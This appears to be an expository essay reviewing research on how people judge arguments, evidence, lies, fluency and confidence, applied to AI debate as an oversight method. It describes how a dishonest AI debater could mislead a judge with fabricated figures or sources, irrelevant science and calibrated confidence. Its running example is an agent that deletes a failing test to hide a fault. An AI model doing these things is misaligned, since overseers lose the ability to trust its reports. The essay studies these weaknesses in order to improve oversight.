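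Hahn and colleagues tested this idea on 72 students, using records that differ in how complete people expect them to be: a library catalogue, a train timetable, a hospital patient's notes and a newspaper archive. Each student rated the strength of one version of the argument for each record. Arguments of the ghosts type averaged 3.36 across all four, on a scale from 0 to 10. The library average was 6.16, so students found it fairly convincing that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing. They were less convinced, at 4.0, that a book is missing because the catalogue doesn't list it as on the shelf. Students evidently considered what each record would have shown, rather than rejecting the whole type of argument.

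### How closely people follow Bayes' rule

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues on subjects such as privatizing public transport. They rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener in the dialogue should now be. Hahn and colleagues varied three features, and each affected the ratings in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts:

| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version |
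|---|---|---|
| Source (such as a research body or passers-by) | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Evidence (positive or negative) | 4.53 | 4.27 |
| Listener's earlier belief (stronger or weaker) | 4.47 | 4.32 |

The source made by far the biggest difference. This experiment can't show whether any of the effects were the right size, because nobody knows exactly how reliable a research body is or what probability "fairly convinced" stands for.

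*Rational argument, rational inference* describes two stricter tests, which made numerical predictions without adjusting the model to fit the answers. In the first, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) used the argument that something is bad because Hitler favoured it. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be by five such arguments, about transport policy, economic policy, a religion, a smoking ban in parks and a children's film. They then estimated what proportion of bad policies, and of good ones, Hitler had been responsible for. For someone who thinks he was responsible for a far larger share of the bad policies than of the good ones, his support is evidence against a policy. Predictions from these estimates accounted for 92% of the variance in ratings across topics.

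In the second test, by Harris and Hahn (2009), participants saw a map of a city divided into 100 squares, on which two or three imperfect witnesses had marked where a body might be. The participants judged how likely the body was to be in a particular area when the witnesses partly disagreed. Bayes' rule accounted for 91% of the variance in their answers, and a simple averaging rule did much worse.

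These figures are impressive, but they are limited evidence about how well a single judge performs. The 92% measures how well the model predicts group averages across five topics. Individual ratings could be much noisier, as single workers' ratings of argument quality were. In the Hitler study, the model used each participant's own probability estimates. Someone who badly overestimates how many bad policies were Hitler's will therefore overrate the argument, and the model will correctly predict that rating.

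Agreement with Bayes' rule therefore tests consistency more than accuracy. A judge in a debate may reason correctly from a wrong estimate of how often software agents clean up after a failed test, and so reach the wrong verdict. The participants who read the maps had most of the relevant numbers in front of them. On unfamiliar subjects, judges would have to get such numbers from the debaters.

A further objection is that someone who wins by shouting down an opponent has done something wrong, even if every statement they made was strong evidence. *Rational argument, rational inference* accepts this and treats rules of discussion and standards of evidence as complementary. AI debate can enforce some of these rules through its design and leave the judge to weigh the evidence. Fixed turns, for example, stop either side from silencing the other.

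A debater can also offer good evidence and still claim too much. One clean test supports a belief of 0.76 in the drug's safety, so a debater who says it proves the drug safe is exaggerating. A judge who asks only whether the evidence is relevant will miss this. The exaggeration would be easier to spot if debaters stated their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues suggest.

### When the two standards conflict

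The disagreement is clearest over personal attacks. In pragma-dialectics, B's remark about the father-in-law is a fallacy because it tries to disqualify A from the discussion. Under Bayes' rule, the remark is relevant evidence, because people recommend their relatives' companies for reasons other than quality, so A's recommendation should count for less. On the Bayesian reading, people may have given the remark an average rating of 3.89 because they recognized that it was partly fair, and the rating is not evidence that they missed a fallacy.

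*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* tested both accounts with a version of the Amsterdam experiment in which participants reported how much their belief changed. The results fitted a Bayesian model but not the pragma-dialectical account, and people were very sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim. In separate experiments reported by The Psychologist, criticism of a scientist's ability reduced belief in the scientist's claims only a little, but doubts about past motives and integrity reduced it substantially. This distinction makes sense if a dishonest scientist is more likely than a mediocre one to report something false.

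The evidential standard matters more for a debate judge, because the verdict is supposed to be about which answer is right. But the Amsterdam experiments are still informative about how people respond to irrelevant remarks. The comment that B's critic has poor statistics too is almost no evidence about whether B's statistics are correct, yet people found it about as reasonable as not. Ratings also depend on the setting. Zenker reports average ratings of 3.66 for "you too" and 2.57 for direct attacks in dialogues set in a scientific discussion, where the instructions stressed that being right mattered most.

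The evidential view also suggests why people might disagree about whether an argument is a fallacy. If arguments range from very weak to very strong, the line between a weak argument and a fallacy is partly a matter of choice. Two people may agree that a clean test should raise belief to 0.76, yet one calls the conclusion "so it is safe" a fallacy and the other a reasonable bet. Much the same happened when workers had to say yes or no on whether they would recommend an argument. Asking for a label such as "slippery slope" adds another source of disagreement, because one argument may fit several labels.

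### Catching fallacies without rejecting sound arguments

Someone who calls every argument fallacious catches every fallacy and is useless as a judge. The share of fallacies a person catches therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound arguments they wrongly reject. Consider two imaginary judges who see equal numbers of fallacious and sound arguments, along with a third who rejects everything:

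| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious arguments rejected | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Sound arguments rejected | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Correct overall | 65% | 65% | 50% |

The suspicious judge catches more than twice as many fallacies as the trusting one but is no more accurate. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of how fallacious it is, that these impressions follow a bell curve for sound arguments and another of the same width for fallacious ones, and that the judge rejects anything above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

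d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of fallacies caught, F is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the suspicious judge, d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. For the trusting judge, it is −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 as well. They are equally good at telling fallacies from sound arguments, and differ only in where they set the threshold. The readiness to reject, separate from any skill at telling the difference, is called response bias.

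If a course on fallacies turned the trusting judge into the suspicious one, the judge's score would rise from 40% to 90% on a test made up only of fallacies, but accuracy would not improve on a test that also included sound arguments. A warning to watch out for tricks could have the same effect. So the lower ratings in scientific discussions are evidence of better judgment only if people still rated fair criticism as reasonable in that setting.

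The Amsterdam experiments partly control for response bias, since participants rated both fallacious and sound remarks. Someone who was just harsh would have rated both low, but the averages usually differ by more than a point. Averages don't give the false-alarm rate, though, and some sound remarks got middling ratings. A sound argument from absurd consequences averaged only 4.39, and a proper response to a demand for proof averaged 4.51. Some participants probably found these remarks unreasonable. A debate judge who made the same mistake would deny the honest side a point it deserved.

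As with ratings of argument quality, the judge's threshold doesn't matter when the judge only has to choose between a sound argument and a fallacious one. Under the same assumptions, and if the judge's impressions of the two arguments are independent, the judge chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 1.03, that is about 77% for both the trusting and the suspicious judge.

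The advantage can disappear if the judge already doubts the side making the sound argument. If that doubt handicaps the argument by one standard deviation, the probability of a correct choice falls from 77% to about 51%.

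## Do people notice when a claim has no support?

A fallacious argument at least offers a reason that the judge can examine. A debater can also make an unsupported assertion, with no evidence or with words that only look like evidence. Even if the judge can't check whether the claim is true, they can still notice that it lacks support and give it little weight.

### Stories in place of evidence

For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about what causes prisoners to return to crime, children to fail at school, and unemployment. She then asked what evidence they would give to convince someone else that the cause they had named was right. Many gave what she calls pseudoevidence, a plausible account of how the cause could produce the effect. Genuine evidence has to bear on whether it actually does. For example, someone who blames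 school failure on uninterested parents gives pseudoevidence if they only explain how a parent's lack of interest could make a child fail. Kuhn would count a comparison between the children of involved and uninvolved parents as genuine evidence, even if the comparison was hypothetical.

People said they knew school failure very well, but only 66% of the college-educated interviewees and 29% of the others gave genuine evidence about it, according to *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995). Baron's (1992) review of Deanna Kuhn's *The Skills of Argument* reports that most interviewees thought their evidence proved them right, and that their confidence was unrelated to the quality of their evidence.

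Kuhn also showed people useless evidence, such as a description of one prisoner that mentioned no possible causes. Most people thought it supported their own theory. When she asked about the evidence, they often answered as if she had asked whether the theory was true. Five graduate students in philosophy all pointed out that the evidence was useless, but Baron wonders what they would have said about useful evidence. Without testing that, we can't tell whether they were better at judging evidence or just more suspicious of it.

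Baron also objects that an explanation of how something works can be evidence. If living tissue contained nothing that responds to magnets, a statistical link between electromagnetic fields and cancer would probably be a coincidence or have some other cause. A plausible explanation therefore makes a causal claim more likely. By Bayes' rule, though, an explanation supports a claim only to the extent that good explanations are easier to find for true claims than for false ones. A skilled debater can probably find a good explanation for either answer, so the judge should give a debater's explanation less weight than the same one from someone with nothing to win.

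### When evidence is scarce

Kuhn's interviewees may have known what good evidence looks like but not had any. To test this, Brem and Rips asked 20 people with at least two years of college for their opinions on 16 issues. Half got Kuhn's question about what evidence they would give. The other half described the ideal evidence, imagining that they had access to any information or technique they needed. Genuine evidence made up 34.8% of the classified answers in the first group and 57.6% in the second.

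The improvement is smaller if we count every answer. Brem and Rips left out answers that fitted neither category, including those that only named an authority, such as a journal or an expert, without saying what it would show. These rose from 6 to 35 when people could imagine any evidence they liked. With all answers included, genuine evidence rose from about 29% to 42%. Stories still made up 31% of answers in this ideal condition, and people were about as satisfied with their general stories as the other group was with theirs.

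Judging evidence is easier than inventing it, so Brem and Rips next wrote eight kinds of support for an opinion on each issue and had students rate their strength. In one experiment, 24 students saw a single piece of support for each opinion. In another, 20 students saw all eight on one page, with encouragement to compare them. These are some of the average ratings, where 7 is the strongest:

| Support for the opinion | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
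|---|---|---|
| General story of cause and effect | 4.09 | 3.24 |
| Story about one particular case | 4.25 | 2.96 |
| Several cases where cause and effect occur together | 4.00 | 3.51 |
| Several cases, with and without the cause | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Field study with random assignment | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Students who saw one item at a time rated stories slightly higher on average than genuine evidence (4.13 against 3.86). With everything on one page, they rated stories lower (3.12 against 3.72). Most of the change came from lower ratings for the stories. The students could evidently tell stories from genuine evidence, but they needed something better to compare a story with, or perhaps the instruction to compare.

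Brem and Rips published a fuller version of this work in 2000. According to Weinstock's *Psychological Research and the Epistemological Approach to Argumentation* (2006), they concluded that people mostly know what a sound argument requires and fall back on explanations when they have too little evidence. Kuhn largely accepted that circumstances matter, noting in *How Do People Know?* (2001) that the preference for explanation depends on context and the strength of the evidence, and that very able undergraduates preferred evidence.

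But Weinstock found that some mock jurors built their verdicts around a story even when they had plenty of evidence, so scarcity doesn't explain everything. These jurors tended to think that one account of events must simply be correct and saw little need to weigh it against others. People who reasoned well about one trial also tended to reason well about an unrelated one. Discussion did little to change how well people reasoned. In an experiment that Kuhn describes, 38% of jurors changed their verdicts after deliberating, but their reasoning was no better than before.

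Few people can say what is wrong with an explanation that has no evidence, even if they prefer evidence. Kuhn describes a test with two arguments for the claim that advertisements make teenagers start smoking. One says that teenagers want to be like the good-looking smokers in the advertisements. The other says that smoking fell after a ban on television advertising. Eighth-graders, community college students and graduate students chose the stronger argument and then discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both. Depending on the group, 0% to 26% mentioned that an explanation might be false or was only a theory.

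Overall, the results favour Brem and Rips's reading for most educated adults, though a minority prefer stories even when evidence is available. This is moderately good news for debate, because an opponent can put real evidence next to a story. It helps less when neither debater has evidence. In the dispute over whether an AI agent deleted a failing test to hide a fault, one debater can say the agent was hiding the fault and the other can say it was tidying up. The judge then has only two stories to compare, whereas the students were helped by comparing a story with evidence.

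### Missing and irrelevant reasons

An even simpler test is whether people notice that a claim has no reason, or an irrelevant one. Researchers usually show people short arguments and ask them to judge whether each is acceptable or flawed, regardless of whether they agree with it. Kelley (2011) used 32 such items in *Putting effort into learning*. Half were acceptable, such as the argument that the United States should allow oil drilling in an Alaskan wildlife preserve because it needs the oil. Eight gave an irrelevant reason, as in the argument that Illinois should not test car emissions because the weather keeps the air moving. The other eight gave no reason, as in the statement that women need to be paid the same as men for the same job.

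People are worse at this than one might expect. Kelley reports that Larson, Britt and Kurby (2009) found students got 66% right before a short tutorial and 72% right after it. The tutorial explained the parts of an argument and gave students practice examples with answers to check. Half the items in Kelley's version of the test were flawed, so someone who accepted every item would score 50%. If the earlier test had the same split, the tutorial took students from about a third of the way between guessing and a perfect score to a little under halfway. Students' estimates of their own ability correlated with their scores at only 0.10, so a developer couldn't find good judges by asking people whether they can spot a bad argument.

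People have trouble mostly when the reason given is irrelevant to the claim. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, describe earlier research in which students struggled to tell whether a reason supported a claim. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* (2026) cites Shaw (1996) for the view that students often rely on intuition or belief instead of evaluating the argument.

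People sometimes fail to notice that a claim has no support because they don't remember exactly what the claim was. Dandotkar, Cruz and Britt, in *Knowing, Thinking, and Learning*, compare two arguments that banks shouldn't charge fees for using cash machines. The reason given in one is that the fees make customers unhappy, and in the other that banks are financial institutions. Earlier studies found that people who remember exactly what an argument claims are better at judging it. Someone who remembers only that the claim was about banks may find both reasons relevant, since both are on that subject. In a long debate, the judge has to remember the exact claim for much longer than participants did in these experiments.

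An irrelevant reason can be particularly misleading when it is true. In one study that Weinstock describes, a speaker supported the claim that aliens exist by saying that the opponent had no imagination. People were more willing to accept this as support when they had been told that the opponent really did lack imagination. Similarly, in a debate where the judge can check some facts but not others, a debater might establish a true but irrelevant fact, and the judge might count it as support for the conclusion.

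### Believing by default

In ordinary conversation, people don't ask for evidence before believing what they hear. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, they presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020) explains that, under this theory, the presumption is sensible because most communication is honest and the benefits of believing it outweigh the harm from an occasional deception.

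People are not very good at detecting lies, even when they are looking for them. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, summarizes Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis of 206 studies, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without help or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. According to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, police officers, court judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices in the same meta-analysis, and both groups averaged between 53% and 55%.

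Suppose these averages came from a single judge, who catches 47% of lies and wrongly rejects 39% of truths. That judge's d′ would be about 0.20, compared with 1.03 for both the trusting and suspicious judges imagined earlier. On the same assumptions as before, this judge would be right about 56% of the time when choosing between one lie and one truth.

Such a judge also depends heavily on how honest the speakers are. If 90% of statements are true, 91% of those the judge believes will be true, so the judge's efforts add only about one percentage point. If only half are true, as when two debaters flatly contradict each other, that figure falls to about 54%. People learn to trust others in settings where most statements are true, but a debate is closer to the case where only half are.

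Presuming honesty can't settle a direct contradiction, since the judge can't believe both sides. The presumption is more dangerous when a false claim goes unchallenged. Debaters have limited space, so if one makes five unsupported assertions in a turn, the opponent may have room to answer only three. A judge who presumes honesty will tend to believe the other two.

### Does the 54% apply to debate?

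Levine thinks the 54% mostly reflects the information researchers gave people. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes what someone says from how they come across. A nervous speaker may be honest and a friendly, confident one may be lying, so people who judge by manner make predictable mistakes. People do better if they know enough about the situation to check a statement against facts or judge whether it is plausible. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (2019) adds that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, from evidence other than the liar's behaviour.

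Thinking harder about a message helps people judge it only if they have useful information to think about. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that deliberation improves accuracy when the content of a message can reveal whether it is true. Levine disputes the account of distrust in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, but that paper also says that people do better when they know the situation and its context.

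On this view, the average from laboratory studies is weak evidence of how well a judge will do when reading a written debate. The judge sees no face and hears no voice that could mislead them, and the opponent has a strong incentive to supply context. But the judge can't check the facts behind an unverifiable claim, and may not know the subject well enough to tell whether the claim is plausible. Levine gives the example of a study that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. Most readers would see only a poor result, while someone who knows the field would notice that it is three standard deviations below the usual average and wonder whether it is right. A debate judge usually wouldn't notice this unless the opponent pointed it out, and would then have to decide whether to believe the opponent.

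So the 54% figure is probably too pessimistic for debates in which the judge can test some of the debaters' claims. It may be about right when the debaters offer only unsupported assertions on a subject the judge doesn't know, since even a perfect reasoner would have little evidence to judge by.

### Details and citations

A debater who expects the judge to look for support can make an unsupported claim look supported, most easily by adding precise details or naming a source.

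Details have some value as a sign of honesty among people, and were one of the five most informative signs in a meta-analysis that Levine discusses. But counting them can mislead. Levine, for example, lacks visual memory and can't honestly describe even a real experience in visual detail. Judges need to consider whether each detail makes sense in context and fits what else they know. Counting details should be even less useful with AI debaters, because a language model can invent a date, a sample size or a decimal place as easily as it can report a real one.

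Hahn and colleagues found that naming a source has a strong effect. It is reasonable to believe a research body more than passers-by if the research body really made the claim. If the judge can't check, the attribution is another unsupported assertion. A citation to a real document has the same problem when the judge can't open it, since the document may be about something else. Software that matches quotations to a source can at least confirm that the quoted words appear in it.

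The ratings that Brem and Rips collected show how this could go wrong in a debate. Students who compared all eight kinds of support gave the highest ratings to field studies, which were described as having an authoritative source, random assignment and a statistically significant result. But Brem and Rips had written these descriptions themselves, and the students had no way to check them. The students may well have taken the facts as given, since they only had to rate how strong the evidence was, but a debate judge can't take a debater's facts as given. Comparing kinds of support helps people see through a story, but it would also help a debater who invents a study, because an honest opponent's true but modest evidence would look weak beside the invented study.

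### Two unsourced figures

Suppose Alice and Bob are arguing about the deleted test. Alice says that when agents of this kind delete a test just after it fails, the test had caught a real fault 83.4% of the time. Bob says 20%. Neither gives a source, and the judge has no other information about the rate.

The judge can infer that at least one debater is wrong, and both may be, since the true figure could be 50%. For simplicity, assume that one of them is right and that the judge has no initial preference. Let *t* be the chance that a debater states a helpful figure when it is true, and *f* the chance when it is false. The chance of hearing both statements is *t* × *f* if Alice is right and *f* × *t* if Bob is right. These are equal, so the judge should still give each side a probability of 0.5. This holds even if debaters are much more likely to state true figures than false ones, as long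 as *t* and *f* are the same for both debaters, which is probably the case when the same model plays both sides.

The result would be different if Bob had said nothing. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, the chance that Alice gives her figure and Bob doesn't give his is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if she is right and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 if he is. The judge should then believe Alice with a probability of about 0.86. Her assertion is good evidence only because Bob would probably have contradicted it if it were false. If he had run out of space, his silence would be much weaker evidence. Bob can cancel her advantage with a single unsupported sentence of denial, whether or not it is true.

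The decimal place in Alice's figure doesn't support her claim by itself, but it suggests that somebody counted cases, so the judge can ask how many. If Alice says twelve, the figure is wrong, because the closest possible result is ten out of twelve, or 83.3%. If she gives a number that could produce the figure, she has shown only that her story is consistent. Asking who counted the cases, how they chose them and what they called a real fault would give Bob more to attack, but Alice can invent these answers too.

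Suppose the judge asks Alice for the source of a figure and she can't name one, and Bob hasn't yet been asked for his. If debaters can name a source for 60% of true figures and make up a convincing one for 30% of false figures, Alice would fail 40% of the time if her figure is true and 70% of the time if it is false. A judge who gave her figure a 50% chance of being true should now give it about 36%, which is a reason to doubt the figure but far from proof that it is false. If Bob can't name a source either, the two are level again, so the judge has to ask both. *Reasoning Dialogues* reports that people's judgments of who has to support a claim depend on the structure of the conversation as well as on what the speakers say, so a judge might wrongly expect support only from the first speaker.

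Even if Alice's 83.4% figure is reliable, it would not settle the debate. It measures how often the deleted tests had caught real faults, but the judge has to decide whether this agent deleted its test to hide one. An agent might delete such a test because it wrongly thought the test was broken. A careful judge would ask Alice how often agents in such cases were hiding something, and would decide on the rest of the evidence or report low confidence until she can support an answer.

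## How far does fluent and confident wording sway judges?

When Alice and Bob give contradictory figures without a source, a judge who reasons perfectly has no preference between them, but a real judge may favor the debater whose statement is easier to read or who sounds surer. Ease of reading and confidence are not good evidence when both debaters are trained to win, so it matters how strongly people respond to wording and whether an opponent can undo the effect.

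### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to read or understand. It depends partly on things unrelated to whether the statement is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and typefaces, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

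In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

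Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is larger. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies, mostly of trivia. People's ratings of a statement's truth rose by 0.39 standard deviations from the first encounter to the second, and they rated repeated statements 0.50 standard deviations above new ones. The effect is well studied. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

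The formula for choosing between a fallacy and a sound argument gives a rough estimate of how much this could affect a verdict. If two claims are otherwise equally plausible, the judge would prefer one in a colour that is easier to read about 54% of the time and a repeated one about 64% of the time. Both figures are probably too high, because these studies usually compare people's average ratings over many statements, which vary less than single verdicts.

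Some related effects have not replicated well. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people believe trivia more readily when it is worded concretely. In a preregistered replication in 2019, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons found smaller effects that could easily be zero. The evidence that repetition makes claims more believable is sounder but narrow, because most studies repeated trivia word for word in one session, with hardly any delay. A debater who makes the same point in every turn does something similar, but the judge also hears someone object to it.

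People can also learn to distrust fluency. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) reports that participants learned to associate ease with falseness, though this was harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour. Feedback might therefore correct judges' trust in a clear layout sooner than their trust in a familiar claim.

A developer can easily give both debaters the same typeface, and if the same model plays both sides, they should write equally well. But the truth may still be harder to explain. In the dispute over the deleted test, "the agent was hiding a fault" takes one short sentence, while the innocent explanation involves a duplicate test and the agent's habit of tidying up. Fluency will cause systematic errors on any kind of question where the honest answer is usually the more complicated one, and will mostly add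 random error where either side is equally likely to have the simpler case.

### Jargon and irrelevant science

A debater might instead try to sound like an expert. Most undergraduates admit to using more complex vocabulary to seem intelligent, according to *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006). But in three experiments in that paper that varied the complexity of a text, readers thought the writer less intelligent when the wording was more complex. Research on fluency would suggest the same, since needlessly long words make a text harder to read. However, a small pilot study in *Expectation States* (Nath, 2007) gives the students' strategy some support, because people thought better of speakers who used formal words.

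Technical content can sway readers more than technical vocabulary does. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues reported that people found explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* objected that people might have been responding to some more general property of the added text. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested one such property, length, separately from neuroscience. Its 322 participants were more satisfied with longer explanations and, independently of length, with explanations that contained neuroscience.

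In a second study, 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They generally picked the good one, but did worse when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This is worrying for debate because the judge also compares two explanations, and a dishonest debater can add irrelevant science to the worse one.

Other attempts to reproduce the appeal of neuroscience have found smaller effects. An earlier experiment had suggested that a picture of a brain makes the accompanying text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated it ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found a combined effect so small that it may be zero. Across 60 experiments with neuroscience in words or pictures, the average effect is small. It is larger on ratings of how satisfying an explanation is than on ratings of how convincing it is or on mock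 jurors' verdicts. Irrelevant science therefore probably changes fewer debate verdicts than the satisfaction ratings suggest.

Complex wording seems to be less persuasive when it only makes the text harder to read, but more persuasive when it looks like another reason to accept the claim. A dishonest debater may be most effective when writing plain sentences with technical content that the judge can't assess.

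### Sounding sure

People usually believe a confident speaker more than a hesitant one, but a mistake can reverse this. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested the effect in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the study, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the sure witness more credible unless the witness made this mistake, in which case they found the uncertain one more credible. They were as likely to convict on the evidence of an uncertain witness who had made the mistake as on that of a sure witness who hadn't.

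The second experiment was closer to a debate, with a confident witness and an uncertain one giving conflicting accounts of a car accident. The 103 participants at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments with two opposing witnesses that credibility depends on whether witnesses had good reason to believe what they said, so being wrong doesn't always make them less credible.

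To measure how far people actually follow confident advice, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either confident or unsure, and either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Sah and colleagues recorded how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way:

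| Adviser | Participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser was right | Participants never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Unsure | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Accurate | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Inaccurate | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Participants who learned the results mostly followed accuracy, and the remaining difference between confident and unsure advisers was not statistically significant. Those who never learned the results had no way to tell which advisers were accurate. They followed confidence almost completely, although they had a chance of winning more by guessing well. Some reliance on confidence was reasonable, because people who sound sure are often somewhat more likely to be right, but these advisers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

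A third group could find out whether the adviser was right, but only by giving up a lottery ticket each time. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence therefore increased the adviser's influence and made people less likely to check.

In a debate, the opponent checks the speaker's claims for the judge. If Alice says confidently that the agent had never deleted a test before, and Bob produces a log of an earlier deletion, the judge should trust Alice less on other points too, and the courtroom experiments suggest that most people will. However, in all these experiments, the experimenter told participants that the speaker had been wrong. If the judge can't open the log, they have only Bob's word, and Alice can deny it just as confidently. The judge is then in much the same position as the participants who never learned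 the results.

The penalty for exposed mistakes also gives debaters a reason to be careful about anything the opponent can disprove and confident about everything else. A judge who sees that Alice is careful about the claims they can check may reasonably infer that she is careful in general, and so believe her more about the claims they can't. This inference is sound when judging most people, but unsafe when judging a system that has learned which of its claims the judge can check.

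A dishonest debater can exploit the same penalty. The witnesses lost credibility over a mistake unrelated to the accident, so a debater with a weak case might look for a trivial mistake in the opponent's case and exaggerate its importance. An honest debater would lose less credibility by stating modest confidence in minor points, as in the scheme Irving and colleagues suggested. Adults seem able to take stated confidence into account. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports experiments in which adults, but not children of five and six, discredited speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

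### Weighing arguments or counting them

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, a general account of when people rely on such clues. "Elaboration" here means thinking through the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and are persuaded mainly by good arguments. People who lack either the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route, and rely more on clues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most people are somewhere in between.

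In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a compulsory new exam. Students who would have left before the exam was introduced were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students who might have to take the exam, extra strong arguments increased agreement, while extra weak ones tended to reduce it.

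The peripheral route probably describes a judge better when the material is beyond their knowledge, however well they are paid. A bonus for correct verdicts gives judges a reason to think hard, as the second group of students had, but it doesn't give them knowledge of the subject. The students in 1984 understood exams and could recognize a weak argument about them. A judge who reads a dispute about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry may be just as motivated and still unable to tell which arguments are weak. The people guessing weights also had a reason to be accurate, and they followed confidence when they had nothing better to go on.

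A judge might be able to follow an argument about whether two statements contradict each other, but have to rely on cues such as confident wording when the same debate turns to a measurement technique. An honest debater can help by moving the disagreement to a point the judge can assess, which is much of what debate is for.

It is also hard to say in advance whether something is a cue or an argument. For example, nine independent reasons are better than three if each has some weight, so a judge who counts reasons goes wrong only by including ones that are worthless or not independent.

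### Longer explanations from AI

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with AI models' answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics, and the others were trivia. Most participants didn't know the answers themselves. When participants overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

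Steyvers and colleagues measured how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often they rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. Participants who read the models' usual explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

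In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than with a short one (24 to 34 words), and least confident when it came with no reasons. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference well within chance.

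Opening an explanation with "I am sure" or "I am not sure" strongly affected participants' confidence in the model's answer. Steyvers and colleagues then counted only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, to simulate a model that sounds sure only when that probability is high. In those cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more often, though their own answers to the questions didn't improve. People therefore benefit from trusting confident wording when it reflects what the model knows, but a debater rewarded for winning has little reason to match its wording to what it knows.

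These participants saw one explanation for one answer. A judge who reads two long explanations for opposite answers can't become more confident in both, so some of the effect should cancel out. The experiment does show that detailed reasons on an unfamiliar subject can be almost useless for judging which answers are right.

### Many claims, some of them false

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, the most effective approach was to give people a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models that were trying to change their minds. The models followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points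 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

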